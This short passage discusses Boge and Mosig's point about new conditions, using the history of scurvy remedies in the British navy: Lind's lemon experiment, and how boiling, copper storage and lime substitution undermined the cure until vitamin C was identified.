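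New conditions are the hardest case, and Boge and Mosig illustrate them with the history of scurvy. In the eighteenth century the naval surgeon James Lind showed by experiment that lemons cured it, and the British navy later gave every sailor a daily ration of lemon juice. For more than a century afterwards the remedy kept failing, and nobody could explain why until chemists identified vitamin C in the 1930s. Suppliers had boiled the juice to preserve it, stored it in copper or replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes, all of which made it less effective. A sailor in 1800 had good reason to drink his lemon juice, even though nobody on board knew that boiling would spoil it.
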